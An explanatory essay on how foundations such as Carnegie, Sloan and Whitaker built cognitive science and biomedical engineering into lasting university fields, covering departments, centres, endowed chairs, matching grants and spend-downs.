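# How philanthropically funded interdisciplinary fields won lasting places in universities

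## What a lasting place in a university consists of

Field building is deliberate spending to create or enlarge a research community, rather than to buy particular results. Private foundations in the United States have done it for many subjects that cross university departments, including cognitive science, bioethics, biomedical engineering, and law and economics. A recent addition is academic AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. A field's founding funder is the foundation or donor that pays for most of its early growth. This support rarely lasts forever, because the funder's board turns to other causes or the funder chooses a spend-down, which means spending the whole endowment by a set date and closing. How much of the field survives then depends largely on how American universities allocate positions and money.

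### Departments, programmes and centres

The most important unit is the department, which appoints and tenures its own faculty and usually grants its own degrees. Tenure protects a professor against dismissal without serious cause. The University of Washington's *Where does tenure reside?* gives the usual rule that, in a school with departments, tenure resides in the department, which is the professor's tenure home. The department also normally keeps the faculty line, a permanent post in the university budget that it can refill when the holder leaves. In practice, a dean has to agree, and deans sometimes move a vacant line elsewhere. When a medieval historian retires, for example, the history department has a claim on the salary, and its members discuss whom to hire next.

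A programme is a teaching arrangement that grants a degree or minor but borrows most of its faculty from departments. A centre or institute is a research unit that usually cannot grant tenure; it may belong to a university or stand alone. Universities set up centres to bridge departments, according to a University of North Carolina draft report on its own centres, and then write rules that stop centres from becoming departments. City College of New York's *1.9 Centers* bars a centre from offering regular courses, conferring degrees or tenure, or appointing faculty on its own. The University of Louisville does not let centres house academic programmes. The University System of Georgia's *Academic & Student Affairs Handbook* describes a centre as "most often an appendage" of an older unit, such as a department.

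Departments and centres also tend to be funded differently. Departments rely mainly on hard money, which is recurring university budget or endowment income, though medical schools are a large exception. Centres rely mainly on soft money, which is grants that expire. Missouri State University's *University Center Policy* defines a centre partly as a unit supported primarily by external grants, contracts, fees and gifts. A centre can employ dozens of people for twenty years without having a faculty line of its own.

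### Why no one has to hire the newcomers

A field that crosses departments starts with no one obliged to hire, promote or replace its people. For example, a philosophy department may choose to hire a philosopher who studies what doctors owe to dying patients, but it also needs people to teach logic. When the philosopher comes up for tenure, the senior colleagues who vote will find that half her papers are in medical journals, and they may not know how to judge them. If she leaves, the department is free to hire a Kant scholar instead. The medical school may admire her work, but it has no faculty position for a philosopher.

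A research centre cannot always appoint its own faculty. The University of Kentucky's *Recommendations of the Senate Council Ad Hoc Committee on Multidisciplinary Centers* (2012) reports that, under the rules then in force, no one could hold a primary appointment in a multidisciplinary research centre, so a director who wanted research faculty had to ask departments to appoint them. Programmes face a similar constraint. The University of Virginia requires every tenured or tenure-track professor to have an appointment in a department that can grant tenure, so all the regular faculty in programmes such as American studies hold joint appointments. These posts are shared between two or more units, one of which usually serves as the tenure home.

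Interdisciplinary fields have gained degrees much more easily than faculty posts of their own. *Beyond Scavenger Hunts and Guided Expeditions* (Monson and Kenyon, 2018) cites a count by the sociologist Steven Brint and colleagues, covering about forty fields that colleges typically organise as interdisciplinary programmes. The number of these programmes granting degrees grew by nearly 250% between 1975 and 2000, while undergraduate enrolment grew by 18%. The paper also describes a survey by Knight, Lattuca and others of 408 programmes at 37 liberal arts colleges. In more than half of them, most of the affiliated faculty had their appointments elsewhere, and in nearly one in four, students could meet the requirements without taking any course that belonged to the programme.

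Knight's group judged a programme's strength by how many credits the degree took, how many of those came from the programme itself, how many of the faculty had appointments in it, and whether the director did. Only 17% of the programmes were strong on all four measures, and 21% were strong on none. The data came from college websites and covered liberal arts colleges, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over to research universities. The general pattern, in which a programme offers a degree but its faculty are appointed in other departments, is what one would expect from the appointment rules.

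### What a foundation can buy

A workshop or conference lasts a few days, though the acquaintances people make there can last much longer. A fellowship pays one person for a year or a few, after which the fellow needs a job from someone else. Money for a new course pays for preparing it, and the course then runs for as long as somebody on the payroll wants to teach it. A centre lasts as long as its grants do. A building stands for decades but doesn't fund any salaries, and the university can move another field into it.

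An endowed chair is a professorship whose salary comes from the income on an invested gift, so in principle it never ends. It is the only thing a donor can buy that is hard money from the first day. Donors still need to check the terms, because some chairs only top up the pay of a professor the university already employs, which gives the field a title but no new post.

Permanence is expensive. Suppose a post costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and support, and the university spends 4.5% of an endowment each year. The endowment must then be

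$250,000 ÷ 0.045 ≈ $5.6 million.

A grant of $1.25 million pays for the same post for five years, at $250,000 a year. If the foundation endowed that money instead, a 4.5% payout would yield about $56,000 a year, less than a quarter of what the post costs. Funding the post permanently would take an endowment of $6.25 million at a 4% payout, or $5 million at 5%. For the income to keep up with pay growing at 3% a year, the fund would have to earn about 7.5% a year, enough to cover both the 4.5% payout and the growth.

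For $5.6 million, a foundation can endow one permanent professorship or pay four professors for five years, with some money left over. A funder who wants a field to grow quickly will be drawn to the second option, betting that the university will take over the salaries when the grant ends. If it does, the foundation will have secured each permanent post for $1.25 million, less than a quarter of the cost of endowing one. Otherwise, the grant will have paid for only five years of each professor's work.

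Much of field building is an effort to improve those odds. A seed grant is a short grant meant to start an activity that others will later pay for. A foundation pays a matching grant only if the university commits money of its own, which gets at least part of the university's commitment in writing while the foundation still has something to offer. Foundations can't impose legal or professional requirements for a field's expertise, but they can pay to bring its people into contact with lawmakers, courts, regulators or professional bodies that can create a need for it. This closeness is called policy proximity, and it appeals to foundations because such requirements don't lapse when a grant ends.

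### Four tests

A field has a lasting place in universities to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. Universities pay for its posts from hard money.
2. Students can earn a degree in it, or have to take a course in it.
3. Someone other than the founding funder pays for its research.
4. When the holders of its posts leave, universities refill those posts with people from the same field.

Fields commonly pass some of the four tests and fail others. A programme that borrows all its teachers passes the degree test without having any faculty posts of its own. Government grants can fund a field's laboratories for decades without any university being obliged to employ the people who work in them. Whether a university refills a post when its holder leaves is probably the most telling test and certainly the slowest to observe. A professor who takes up a new post at 35 may stay until 70, so a post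 created in 1990 may only now need refilling for the first time.

Hard money does not guarantee a field a lasting place either. Brint, Proctor and colleagues (2012) examined the catalogues of 286 American four-year colleges and universities in *The Market Model and the Growth and Decline of Academic Fields*. Between 1980 and 2000, the number of institutions with botany departments fell from 27 to 13 and the number with zoology departments from 24 to 9, while the number with molecular and cell biology departments rose from 8 to 22. Biologists were regrouping by the processes they studied instead of by kingdom. Many of the old faculty positions presumably moved into broader biology departments, which had no obligation to replace a botanist with another botanist.

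The four tests don't measure whether a field became intellectually unified. Its members may have departments, degrees and federal grants but share no theory and read different journals. Sometimes existing departments adopt a set of ideas so thoroughly that nobody sees the need for a new department, and the posts for work on those ideas are then in the older disciplines.

### How new fields get admitted

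Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat the way a new field establishes itself as something close to a social movement. A group of scholars has a more or less coherent programme for changing what others in their area do, and the programme is contentious because it would take attention, power and other scarce resources from the people who now have them. Muehlhauser (2014), in the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes the theory's four propositions. Such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the dominant tendencies of the day. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as research funding, jobs and prestige, and when it has places where members can spend sustained time with potential recruits. Success also depends on how well members connect their ideas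 to the concerns of people already in the field.

A foundation can do a good deal to provide resources and places to recruit, since fellowships, summer schools and centres supply both. It has much less influence over whether eminent scholars are discontented. If the theory is right, a funder does better to support a dispute that senior scholars have already started than to try to start one.

Frickel and Gross drew on failed movements as well as successful ones, but they offered their propositions as a starting point. In an interview nine years later, Frickel said that, as a practical recipe, the theory was "still under development". Hambrick and Chen (2008), in *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, gave a related account, in which a new field has to set itself apart, mobilise people and build legitimacy. They based it on the rise of one field, strategic management.

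Brint and colleagues studied the question quantitatively and gave more of the credit to demand. They ranked fields by how widely colleges had adopted them over the period, counting departments, schools and degree-granting programmes, and compared that ranking with several others. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 for growth in the number of students taking degrees in a field, and 0.57 for gifts of between $100,000 and $1 million, for which the data covered only the 1990s. It was 0.30 for gifts of $1 million or more and 0.21 for spending by the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of non-medical science, but neither of these two correlations was statistically distinguishable from chance.

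Brint and colleagues suggest that the density of giving matters more than the size of the largest gifts, perhaps because very large gifts go to a few wealthy institutions. The correlation would look the same if donors simply gave to fields that were already growing, so it is weak grounds for a founding funder to spread its money over many campuses. The donor comparison also covers only 22 broad fields. Because the count treats a programme with borrowed faculty like a department with its own, it measures how widely a field spread but gives little evidence of how secure its place was.

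### The trouble with the histories

People mostly write histories of fields that lasted. A field with departments and a professional society has members who want its history written and an archive to draw on, while one that dissolved in its second decade may leave little more than grant reports. Someone comparing the survivors will find that they all held workshops and paid fellows, but perhaps the forgotten fields did too. The same bias can affect statistics. Brint and colleagues report that eighteen core fields barely changed between 1980 and 2000, but they define a core field as one present at half or more of the colleges in both years, so a field that had collapsed in between could not have qualified.

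A second difficulty is timing. Foundations tend to fund a subject when it is already in the news because of a new technology, a scandal or a war, so the field's growth has at least two possible causes, the money and the attention. Separating them would require a comparison with similar fields or universities that did not get the money, and few studies include one.

The closest thing to a general survey is Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. Luke Muehlhauser, the 2014 interviewer, wrote it in 2017 for the grantmaker, which was then deciding how to build up research on the risks of advanced AI. He gathered candidate cases from the organisation's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, a published almanac of American giving, colleagues and his own knowledge. He chose among them mostly by how closely they resembled the AI risk field of mid-2016 and whether good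 sources existed. The need for good sources biases the sample towards fields that survived, though he included two fields that grew very slowly, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. He investigated bioethics fairly thoroughly and describes his other investigations as quicker and more impressionistic.

His main finding is that people have already tried most of the "obvious" methods of building up a young field, and that those methods often work. For academic research, he lists workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and requests for proposals. He also found that fields differ hugely in who paid for them, how actively the funders steered, and how much of the growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events such as a change in geopolitics. Even for bioethics, the case he knew best, he offers only an impression that the field would have grown much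 more slowly without its early philanthropic funders, and he adds that "it's hard to know for sure". He was also judging whether young fields grew, and a method can help a field grow without leaving any post that a university will refill.

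## Seed grants that spread cognitive science across universities

Cognitive science is the study of the mind across several disciplines, chiefly psychology, linguistics and computer science, and to a lesser extent philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. Two foundations paid for much of its early organisation in the United States. The Carnegie Corporation of New York supported a centre at Harvard in the 1960s, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made grants to several universities from the late 1970s. Sloan's grants helped researchers in different departments talk to one another, which costs far less than funding permanent posts. The grants seem to have been good value, since the field still has a society, a journal, dozens of degrees and a few departments, although much of what survives is in psychology departments.

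The ideas behind cognitive science came before the funding. In the 1940s, most experimental psychologists in the United States were behaviourists, who confined themselves to observable behaviour and avoided talk of plans or expectations. The psychologist George Miller was one of those who broke with them. His paper *The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003) dates the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic, the linguist Noam Chomsky set out a formal theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that all three lines of work were parts of a larger whole. Frickel and Gross would expect a movement to start with able scholars like these, who had a complaint against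 the dominant doctrine.

### The Harvard centre

Jerome Bruner, who founded the Harvard centre with Miller, already knew how hard it was to cross departments. In 1945 he sought an appointment in Harvard's sociology department. According to *Instituting the science of mind* (Cohen-Cole, 2007), the leading psychologists supported him, as did some of those who could vote in the department. Two sociologists, Pitirim Sorokin and Carle Zimmerman, blocked the appointment because they thought his interests and methods were too far from their field.

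Setting up a centre avoided that kind of vote. In 1960 Bruner obtained a grant from Carnegie, and McGeorge Bundy, a dean, provided space. A group that had been calling itself the Cognition Project became the Center for Cognitive Studies. Those who spent time there included Chomsky, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan.

Cohen-Cole describes the early Center as a place where people traded research tools, the methods and concepts of one discipline that could be used in another. He compares it to a Moroccan bazaar, where buyers and sellers learn what goods are worth through long haggling. Miller's use of Chomsky's grammar shows what such a trade could involve. Chomsky's theory included transformations, rules for turning one sentence structure into another, such as a statement into a question. Miller hypothesized that if people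 carry out transformations when they understand a sentence, sentences with more transformations should take more effort. Abrahamsen and Bechtel report in *History and core themes* that in 1962 he found people did have more trouble processing and remembering those sentences.

Later experiments gave mixed results. By 1970 even researchers sympathetic to Chomsky had concluded that the relation between grammar and mental processing was more abstract than Miller had thought. Psychologists also realised that Chomsky wanted a theory of language itself and had little interest in how people learn or use it, according to the historical essay *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?*, so psychologists and linguists could continue their work without each other.

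Cohen-Cole finds a similar drift in the Center as a whole. After several years, its researchers were mostly working in parallel. A likely reason is that the young researchers needed jobs in departments, and a psychology department would judge them on their work in psychology. Cohen-Cole calls the first phase interdisciplinary and the second multidisciplinary, a distinction that later became the main issue in the argument over whether cognitive science had succeeded.

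The Center closed in 1972. Its directors had applied to the National Institutes of Health for federal money in December 1965. Miller moved to Rockefeller University in the late 1960s and Bruner left for Oxford in 1972. The simplest explanation is that the Center depended on its two founders and closed once both had left, but the dates don't rule out a shortage of money.

Miller calls the Center a success because its "bright young graduates" became important psychologists who were unafraid of words like "mind" and "expectation". By that standard, Carnegie's grant worked as a fellowship scheme. It left Harvard with no unit in the field, but other universities hired people from the Center. One of them, the psychologist Donald Norman, went to the new University of California campus at San Diego, which Sloan later funded.

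### How Sloan chose its field

By the mid-1970s, Sloan had just finished a programme that helped establish neuroscience. Two of its vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, thought the next step was to bridge the gap between brain and mind. People at Harvard called the subject cognitive studies, and those at Carnegie Mellon called it information-processing psychology. White and Singer settled on "cognitive science", the name used at the San Diego campus in La Jolla.

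Miller heard of the plan in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a member of the foundation's staff. As Miller remembers it, Klivington had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was considering recommending that Sloan invest in artificial intelligence. Miller lobbied against this, "shamelessly" by his own account. He argued that the money would be spent on computers and that artificial intelligence was only part of a much larger movement spanning at least six disciplines. He regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy as peripheral. Sloan welcomed the argument because it was sensitive at the time to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment.

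Cognitive science is therefore broad partly because a foundation wanted to be seen spreading its money around. A programme in artificial intelligence would clearly have belonged in computer science departments, but probably on fewer campuses. Because cognitive science included six disciplines, most large universities had people who could apply. The disadvantage was that no department had reason to regard the field as mainly its own.

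In 1978, Sloan assembled a committee to report on the state of the field. It met once, in Kansas City. Each member knew his own discipline and "two or three interesting findings in other fields". After hours of discussion, the experts in one discipline were unwilling to judge another. Each member summarized his own discipline, and Miller and his co-editors, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker, "patched together a report" from the summaries.

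The report's one figure placed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon. The committee drew lines between eleven of the fifteen possible pairs. Each line stood for an existing area of research that used the tools of both disciplines. Psycholinguistics, for example, joined psychology to linguistics, and computational linguistics joined linguistics to computer science. By 2003, Miller believed that respectable research existed for all fifteen pairs. However, research can connect every pair without there being any theory or method that all six disciplines share.

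*Stabilizing cognition*, a study of the report, argues that the report helped to institutionalise the idea of "cognition" in a form that people could use in several ways. That must have made recruitment easier, since a linguist and a neuroscientist could both join without agreeing on what the word meant.

### What the grants paid for

After a second committee had reviewed the report, Sloan accepted it and made grants to several universities, on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Miller places the grants after the report, but Chapin (1982), in *ACL in 1977*, dates the first to 1977, so the committee was probably shaping a programme that had already begun making grants.

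A university could meet Sloan's condition without creating any faculty positions. According to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, the foundation led the effort to set up interdisciplinary centres at selected universities. Miller recalls that seminars, colloquia and symposia flourished for several years, and that many scholars became "familiar with and tolerant of" work in other disciplines.

Chapin worked at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and had been president of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 1977. Five years later, he thought it clear that Sloan's programme had greatly increased theoretical linguists' interest in computational linguistics, but he expected the rest of the results to remain unknown for a long time. His testimony is useful because it is early and concerns a specific change. Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical School used one of the smaller grants to start what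 became cognitive neuroscience. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reported that two other foundations later put up $12 million for the field.

Miller writes that Sloan "did not follow up this initiative", but he gives no reason and no total for the spending. The Sloan Foundation's online *Grants Database* goes back only to 2008 and leaves out completed programmes, so it is hard to tell how much Sloan spent on each thing that survived.

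The effect of the grants is also hard to separate from what was happening anyway. The term "cognitive science" appeared in print in two books in 1975, and the journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977, when Sloan was only starting to fund the field. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, cite an analysis by Engelen of which researchers were cited together, which found that the cognitive approach had largely replaced behaviourism within psychology by the late 1970s. Psychology departments were already hiring cognitive psychologists, so Sloan can take little credit for those hires. It more plausibly contributed to the links between disciplines.

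### A department at San Diego and a programme at Berkeley

San Diego began building a group in cognitive psychology long before Sloan's grant. George Mandler became the first chair of its psychology department in 1965 and hired three young cognitive psychologists: Norman, David Rumelhart and Peter Lindsay. Their group produced one of the two 1975 books that introduced the field's name. Abrahamsen and Bechtel count the 1979 La Jolla Conference on Cognitive Science among the products of the Sloan grant. It was the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, which took over the journal the following year. A conference grant to one campus thus helped to launch a society that still meets every year, more than forty years later.

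The campus also created an interdisciplinary PhD, and in 1986 it decided to establish a Department of Cognitive Science, the first in the world. UC San Diego calls the decision "the logical outcome" of the classes, seminars and joint research already under way there. A doctoral programme needs staff to teach and supervise students every year, which gives a dean a practical reason to create posts.

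San Diego also had strong research to offer. In the early 1980s, Rumelhart, James McClelland and others there revived the use of artificial neural networks, computer programs made of many simple connected units, as models of the mind. They published their two-volume account in 1986, the year of the decision on the department. Few campuses could have made a comparable case to a dean, even with a Sloan grant.

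Robert Glushko, who earned his doctorate at UC San Diego in 1979, and Pamela Samuelson later gave the department $4 million for four endowed chairs in cognitive science, according to the university. If the chairs share the gift equally, each yields about $45,000 a year at a 4.5% payout, which presumably supplements a salary the university pays. A donor can endow professorships on these terms only where the posts already exist.

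Berkeley was also prominent in the early field. The linguists George Lakoff and Charles Fillmore, both active in the Cognitive Science Society's first years, taught there. The university has kept cognitive science as a programme. UC Berkeley's *Cognitive Science* lists an undergraduate major and more than 40 affiliated faculty from various departments. Students who want graduate training can get it in an affiliated discipline such as psychology. Those who choose psychology will probably earn a doctorate in it and apply for jobs in psychology departments.

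Two universities built up the field much later. At the University of California's Merced campus, two founding faculty members started planning a cognitive science programme in 2004, a year before the campus opened, while based at a disused air force base. UC Merced's *CIS History* records that one had been a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and the other at San Diego. The new campus had no long-established departments to defend their claims on faculty positions, which must have helped. In Canada, Carleton University renamed its Institute of Cognitive Science a department in 2020. By then, universities could copy a model San Diego had developed decades earlier.

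### Thirty-three degrees with no course in common

In 1993 the NSF held a workshop on undergraduate education in cognitive science. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993) reports that there were already enough programmes for the organisers to survey a sample. The fullest account of what these degrees contained came about 25 years later.

*What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the field had become a coherent discipline. *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020) describes the four indicators it used. The first two were citation patterns in the journal *Cognitive Science* between 2000 and 2018 and the departments where the journal's authors worked. The third was the subject in which faculty at cognitive science departments had earned their doctorates. The fourth was the required courses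 of 33 North American bachelor's programmes in 2018.

Only four cognitive science departments granted PhDs. Their faculty had come disproportionately from psychology, and the mix of other disciplines varied considerably between departments. Professors of mathematics or philosophy, by comparison, normally hold doctorates in the subject they teach.

No course was required by all 33 bachelor's programmes. Goldrick's *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field* reproduces the study's chart of the share of required coursework that was explicitly about cognitive science. The share was more than half in 8 programmes (24%) and a quarter or less in 18 (55%). Seven (21%) required no explicit cognitive science course. None had anthropology among its core requirements, although it was one of the six disciplines in the 1978 report's hexagon.

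The 21% figure is about normal for programmes of this type. Knight's group found the same gap in nearly one in four interdisciplinary programmes at liberal arts colleges, though the comparison is rough because the two studies counted courses differently and covered different institutions. The similarity suggests that the gap comes more from borrowing faculty, which most interdisciplinary programmes do, than from anything particular to the study of the mind.

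Núñez's team also relied on labels, counting a course only if it had a cognitive science code or the words "cognitive science" in its title. A linguistics course on how children learn grammar would not count, even if it dealt with questions from the 1978 report every week. The figures are better evidence of how much teaching the programmes controlled than of how much cognitive science students learned.

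### Psychology's share of the journals

The citation and authorship results pointed to psychology as well, and Núñez and colleagues concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the field. Other researchers have counted in different ways:

| Measure | Period | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the first volume of *Cognitive Science*, by authors' discipline (Abrahamsen and Bechtel) | 1977 | 6 of 15, and 1 more shared with computer science |
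| Articles in two issues a year of the same journal (Gentner's count, cited by Abburu and Mukherjee) | 1978 and 2008 | about 25%, then about 50% |
| Submissions to the same journal, by the discipline the authors chose (Cooper's count, cited by Abburu and Mukherjee) | 2002–2008 and 2015–2019 | about 78%, then about 70% |
| First authors' departments in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* (Abburu and Mukherjee) | 2012–2022 | 57% |

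The early samples are tiny, which is probably why the figures for 1977 and 1978 differ so much. Psychology's share has clearly grown since the journal began, when computer scientists wrote more of the articles than psychologists did. It is less certain that the share is still growing, because Cooper's figures fell. Abburu and Mukherjee also found that 59% of first authors in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, came from psychology departments, almost the same share as in the two cognitive science journals. Computer science and linguistics each supplied about 10% of first authors in *Cognitive Science* and the society's conference proceedings.

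An author's department is a poor measure of what the author does. A psychologist who builds computer models of how people understand sentences appears in these counts simply as a psychologist. Few universities have a department of cognitive science, so most people in the field work in other departments. If psychology departments did most of the hiring, even a fully integrated field would look like psychology in these counts.

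The topics also overlap heavily, but Abburu and Mukherjee found that the cognitive science journals gave more prominence to computational modelling and language acquisition. They also cite two 2022 studies that found interdisciplinary work was increasing. *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) used other bibliometric measures and likewise found a more varied field than Núñez's team did.

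Núñez and colleagues think other disciplines gradually lost interest in the field's founding idea that thinking is a form of computation, and cognitive psychologists remained because the idea suited them best. They doubt that psychology actively took over the field. They also point out that the word "cognitive" is ambiguous. In psychology it usually refers to the information-processing approach, while "cognitive linguistics" is a school that arose in opposition to Chomsky, whose work had given linguistics its place in the field. The word's vagueness had helped Sloan's committee bring six disciplines together, but it later made it harder for them to agree.

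Promotion decisions may also be part of the reason. Sloan paid for communication for a few years and then stopped. Linguists and computer scientists who had enjoyed the seminars still needed their own departments to promote them, and those departments had no particular reason to reward an article in *Cognitive Science*, which for a cognitive psychologist counted as ordinary work in the discipline. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the way universities evaluate their staff.

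### Whether a lasting field has to be an integrated one

The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published eleven commentaries on the verdict of Núñez and colleagues. Several writers denied that cognitive science needed to become a unified discipline. Gentner (2019) titled her commentary *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*. Another reply, according to its abstract on PhilArchive, argues that many early researchers never intended to create a unified discipline, but agrees that the balance between disciplines has changed.

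The founders' views were mixed. Miller came to prefer the plural "the cognitive sciences", and his committee's hexagon fits that preference. But he also wrote that he still could not resist the appeal of the "original dream of a unified science". Núñez and colleagues judged the field by an ambition that some of its founders had, but Sloan's condition required only that the disciplines communicate.

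Other respondents thought it was too early to declare cognitive science dead. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, agrees that Núñez's team identified important features of the field but rejects their conclusion that it is at an end. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts that their account may be accurate but still finds cognitive science "alive and well", on a path its founders did not expect. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, take the middle view that the field has converged in many ways with cognitive psychology but kept a distinctive interdisciplinary character.

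McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, go furthest, describing the field as thriving in both research and education. The claim about education is harder to accept. Cognitive science degrees have spread, but many have almost no staff of their own. Goldrick, who teaches at Northwestern University, reported in a 2025 presentation that the major there takes 14 courses, of which two required courses and about two electives are specifically for cognitive science students. The programme has half of one dedicated faculty post.

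A programme like this can last for a very long time because closing it would save the university little more than half a salary. The psychology and linguistics departments would still teach most of the courses to their own students. But half a post also limits the programme to an introductory course and perhaps a seminar, so students have to make most of the connections between disciplines themselves. Goldrick calls single-discipline training "a fact of life for non-departmental programs". He recommends using the few courses a programme does control to make students practise moving between disciplines, which is sensible when the programme cannot hire.

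A field can therefore last without becoming integrated, and lasting costs much less than integration. Seed grants for seminars and conferences helped cognitive science form a society and a wide network of scholars, and many universities found they could offer a degree at little extra cost. Integration seems to need people employed to teach and study the subject as a whole, and Sloan's condition did not require universities to have any.

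A department does not guarantee integration either. Núñez and Rigoli both belonged to San Diego's when they presented the evidence that the field had failed to integrate. This may be partly because a department founded in 1986 had to recruit from the older disciplines, since hardly anyone yet had a doctorate in cognitive science. Departments that grant PhDs can now hire their own graduates, as Carleton did in 2021 when it appointed Mary Kelly.

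## Matched grants that founded biomedical engineering departments

Biomedical engineers design devices such as heart pumps, medical scanners and artificial joints, so their field needs engineering and medical schools to work together. Its main private funder in the United States was the Whitaker Foundation, which made grants from 1976 until it closed in 2006. Sloan had asked universities only to get people in different disciplines talking. Whitaker also asked them to spend their own money, and it encouraged them to form departments because it saw that centres and institutes tend not to last. The number of departments in the field rose from 22 in the early 1990s to nearly 75 in 2006, although Whitaker did not pay for all of them.

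### A bequest with a time limit

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer, built a small maker of electrical connectors into the international company AMP. He paid for a professorship in technology and health science at MIT and a vascular institute at Boston University. He died in 1975, and he and his wife Helen left $131 million to a foundation. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation’s Demise* (2006), his will gave the foundation no clearer mission than to "improve people's lives". His family chose biomedical engineering because he had cared about the field. The founding papers suggested spending the whole endowment within 40 years of his death.

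The foundation began with research grants, mostly to young academics whom the federal agencies were turning away. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, thought proposals with a lot of engineering belonged at the NSF, while the NSF thought medical proposals belonged at NIH. NIH also wanted applicants to test a hypothesis, and someone proposing to design a better instrument didn't have one. Chien (2004), in *The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering*, recalls that such work was almost impossible to fund.

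A Whitaker grant let a new professor produce the results that a federal application needed. Bloom (2005), in *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*, quotes Darrell Irvine, who received one of the last Whitaker grants, for his work on immune cells. He had "a limited track record and limited data", and thought NIH would almost certainly have refused him. By 2005 he had results to show NIH.

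These grants helped individuals, but the field grew slowly. In his foreword to the Biomedical Engineering Society's *Celebrating 35 years of Biomedical Engineering*, Peter Katona, the foundation's last president, writes that about 40 American programmes granted degrees in the subject in 1975 and only about 50 in 1990.

### Deciding to close

In 1990 the foundation's governing committee, chaired by the founder's daughter, Ruth Whitaker Holmes, first seriously discussed closing the foundation, and it decided to do so the next year. The committee wanted to respect her father's wishes, and it had seen other foundations drift from their missions after their donors died. It also thought that a modest foundation could change universities only by spending heavily for a short time.

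A spend-down raises the annual budget considerably. If a fund earns a return *r* each year and pays out equal amounts until it is empty after *n* years, each payment is this share of the starting fund:

*r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

A $100 million fund that earned 7% a year and had 15 years to go could pay out about $11 million, or 11%, a year until it closed, compared with $5 million at the 5% payout typical of permanent foundations. Whitaker's spending rose by a much larger factor, from $14 million a year to between $60 million and $70 million, according to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. The stock market boom of the 1990s probably accounts for most of the difference.

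The boom also created a risk, because a foundation that promised five-year grants and then lost a third of its money might not recover before it closed. Whitaker gradually moved its endowment from shares into corporate bonds and finally into US Treasury bonds. It had once expected to spend nearly $1 billion on the field but spent about $710 million. The fall in share prices after 2000 may partly explain the difference.

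The foundation hired Katona in 1991 to design its grants to universities. UNC Charlotte's *Board of Advisors* records that he had chaired the biomedical engineering department at Case Western Reserve University for eight years and then run the NSF's programme in the field, so he knew what a department needs from a dean and how federal reviewers treated his colleagues.

The Whitaker Foundation required universities to match its grants, or come close, hoping they would keep paying after it closed. From the mid-1990s it talked to other funders about taking over, and later in the decade it told university leaders and scientific conferences that it planned to close. The Wallace H. Coulter Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute later funded bioengineering. The published closing date probably made the matching rule more effective, because universities that knew they could not renew their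 grants had to plan to pay the salaries themselves. But once the foundation closed, it could not object if a university broke its promise.

Anderson reported in *Whitaker F'dn awards to end* that the final 44 research grants, announced in 2003, totalled just over $10 million and went to 34 institutions. The staff spent the remaining three years managing existing grants, holding meetings and evaluating the foundation's effect. They closed the office at the end of June 2006, seven months after the John M. Olin Foundation, a funder of law and economics, also closed by design. One Whitaker programme continued, with $20 million for young American bioengineers to do research abroad. The Institute of International Education would run it for up to 15 years.

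### Boston University's $32 million

Boston University already had a well-regarded biomedical engineering department when it applied for a Leadership Award, the Whitaker Foundation's matched grant for universities that were already prominent in the field. Only three universities won one. According to B.U. Bridge's *A bonanza for biomedical engineering programs* (2001), the foundation would pay $14 million over five years and the university would add $18 million, or about $1.29 for each foundation dollar.

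The money was for twelve new professors, graduate fellowships, courses and laboratories. B.U. Bridge (2003) reported that the university had filled eight of the twelve posts by November 2003. It later filled the other four and used part of the grant for a new Life Science and Engineering Building. The new professors held secondary appointments in eight other departments, including pharmacology and physics. Kenneth Lutchen, who chaired the department, said in BU Today's *A milestone for biomedical engineering* that they had to do it all "soup-to-nuts, in five years". The award ended on 30 June 2006, just as the foundation was closing.

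At the illustrative $250,000 a year per post used earlier, twelve professors cost $3 million a year. Endowing the posts at a 4.5% payout would have taken about $67 million, nearly five times Whitaker's grant. The foundation instead helped with the first five years and left the university to pay for the next thirty. By the end of those five years, the university had enrolled students and fitted out laboratories for the subject, so letting the posts lapse would have wasted much of its own $18 million.

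The university called the entire $32 million new funding. That may be right, but a university's share of a matched grant can include space or staff time it would have paid for anyway, so $18 million is best treated as an upper limit on the additional funding that Whitaker's money prompted.

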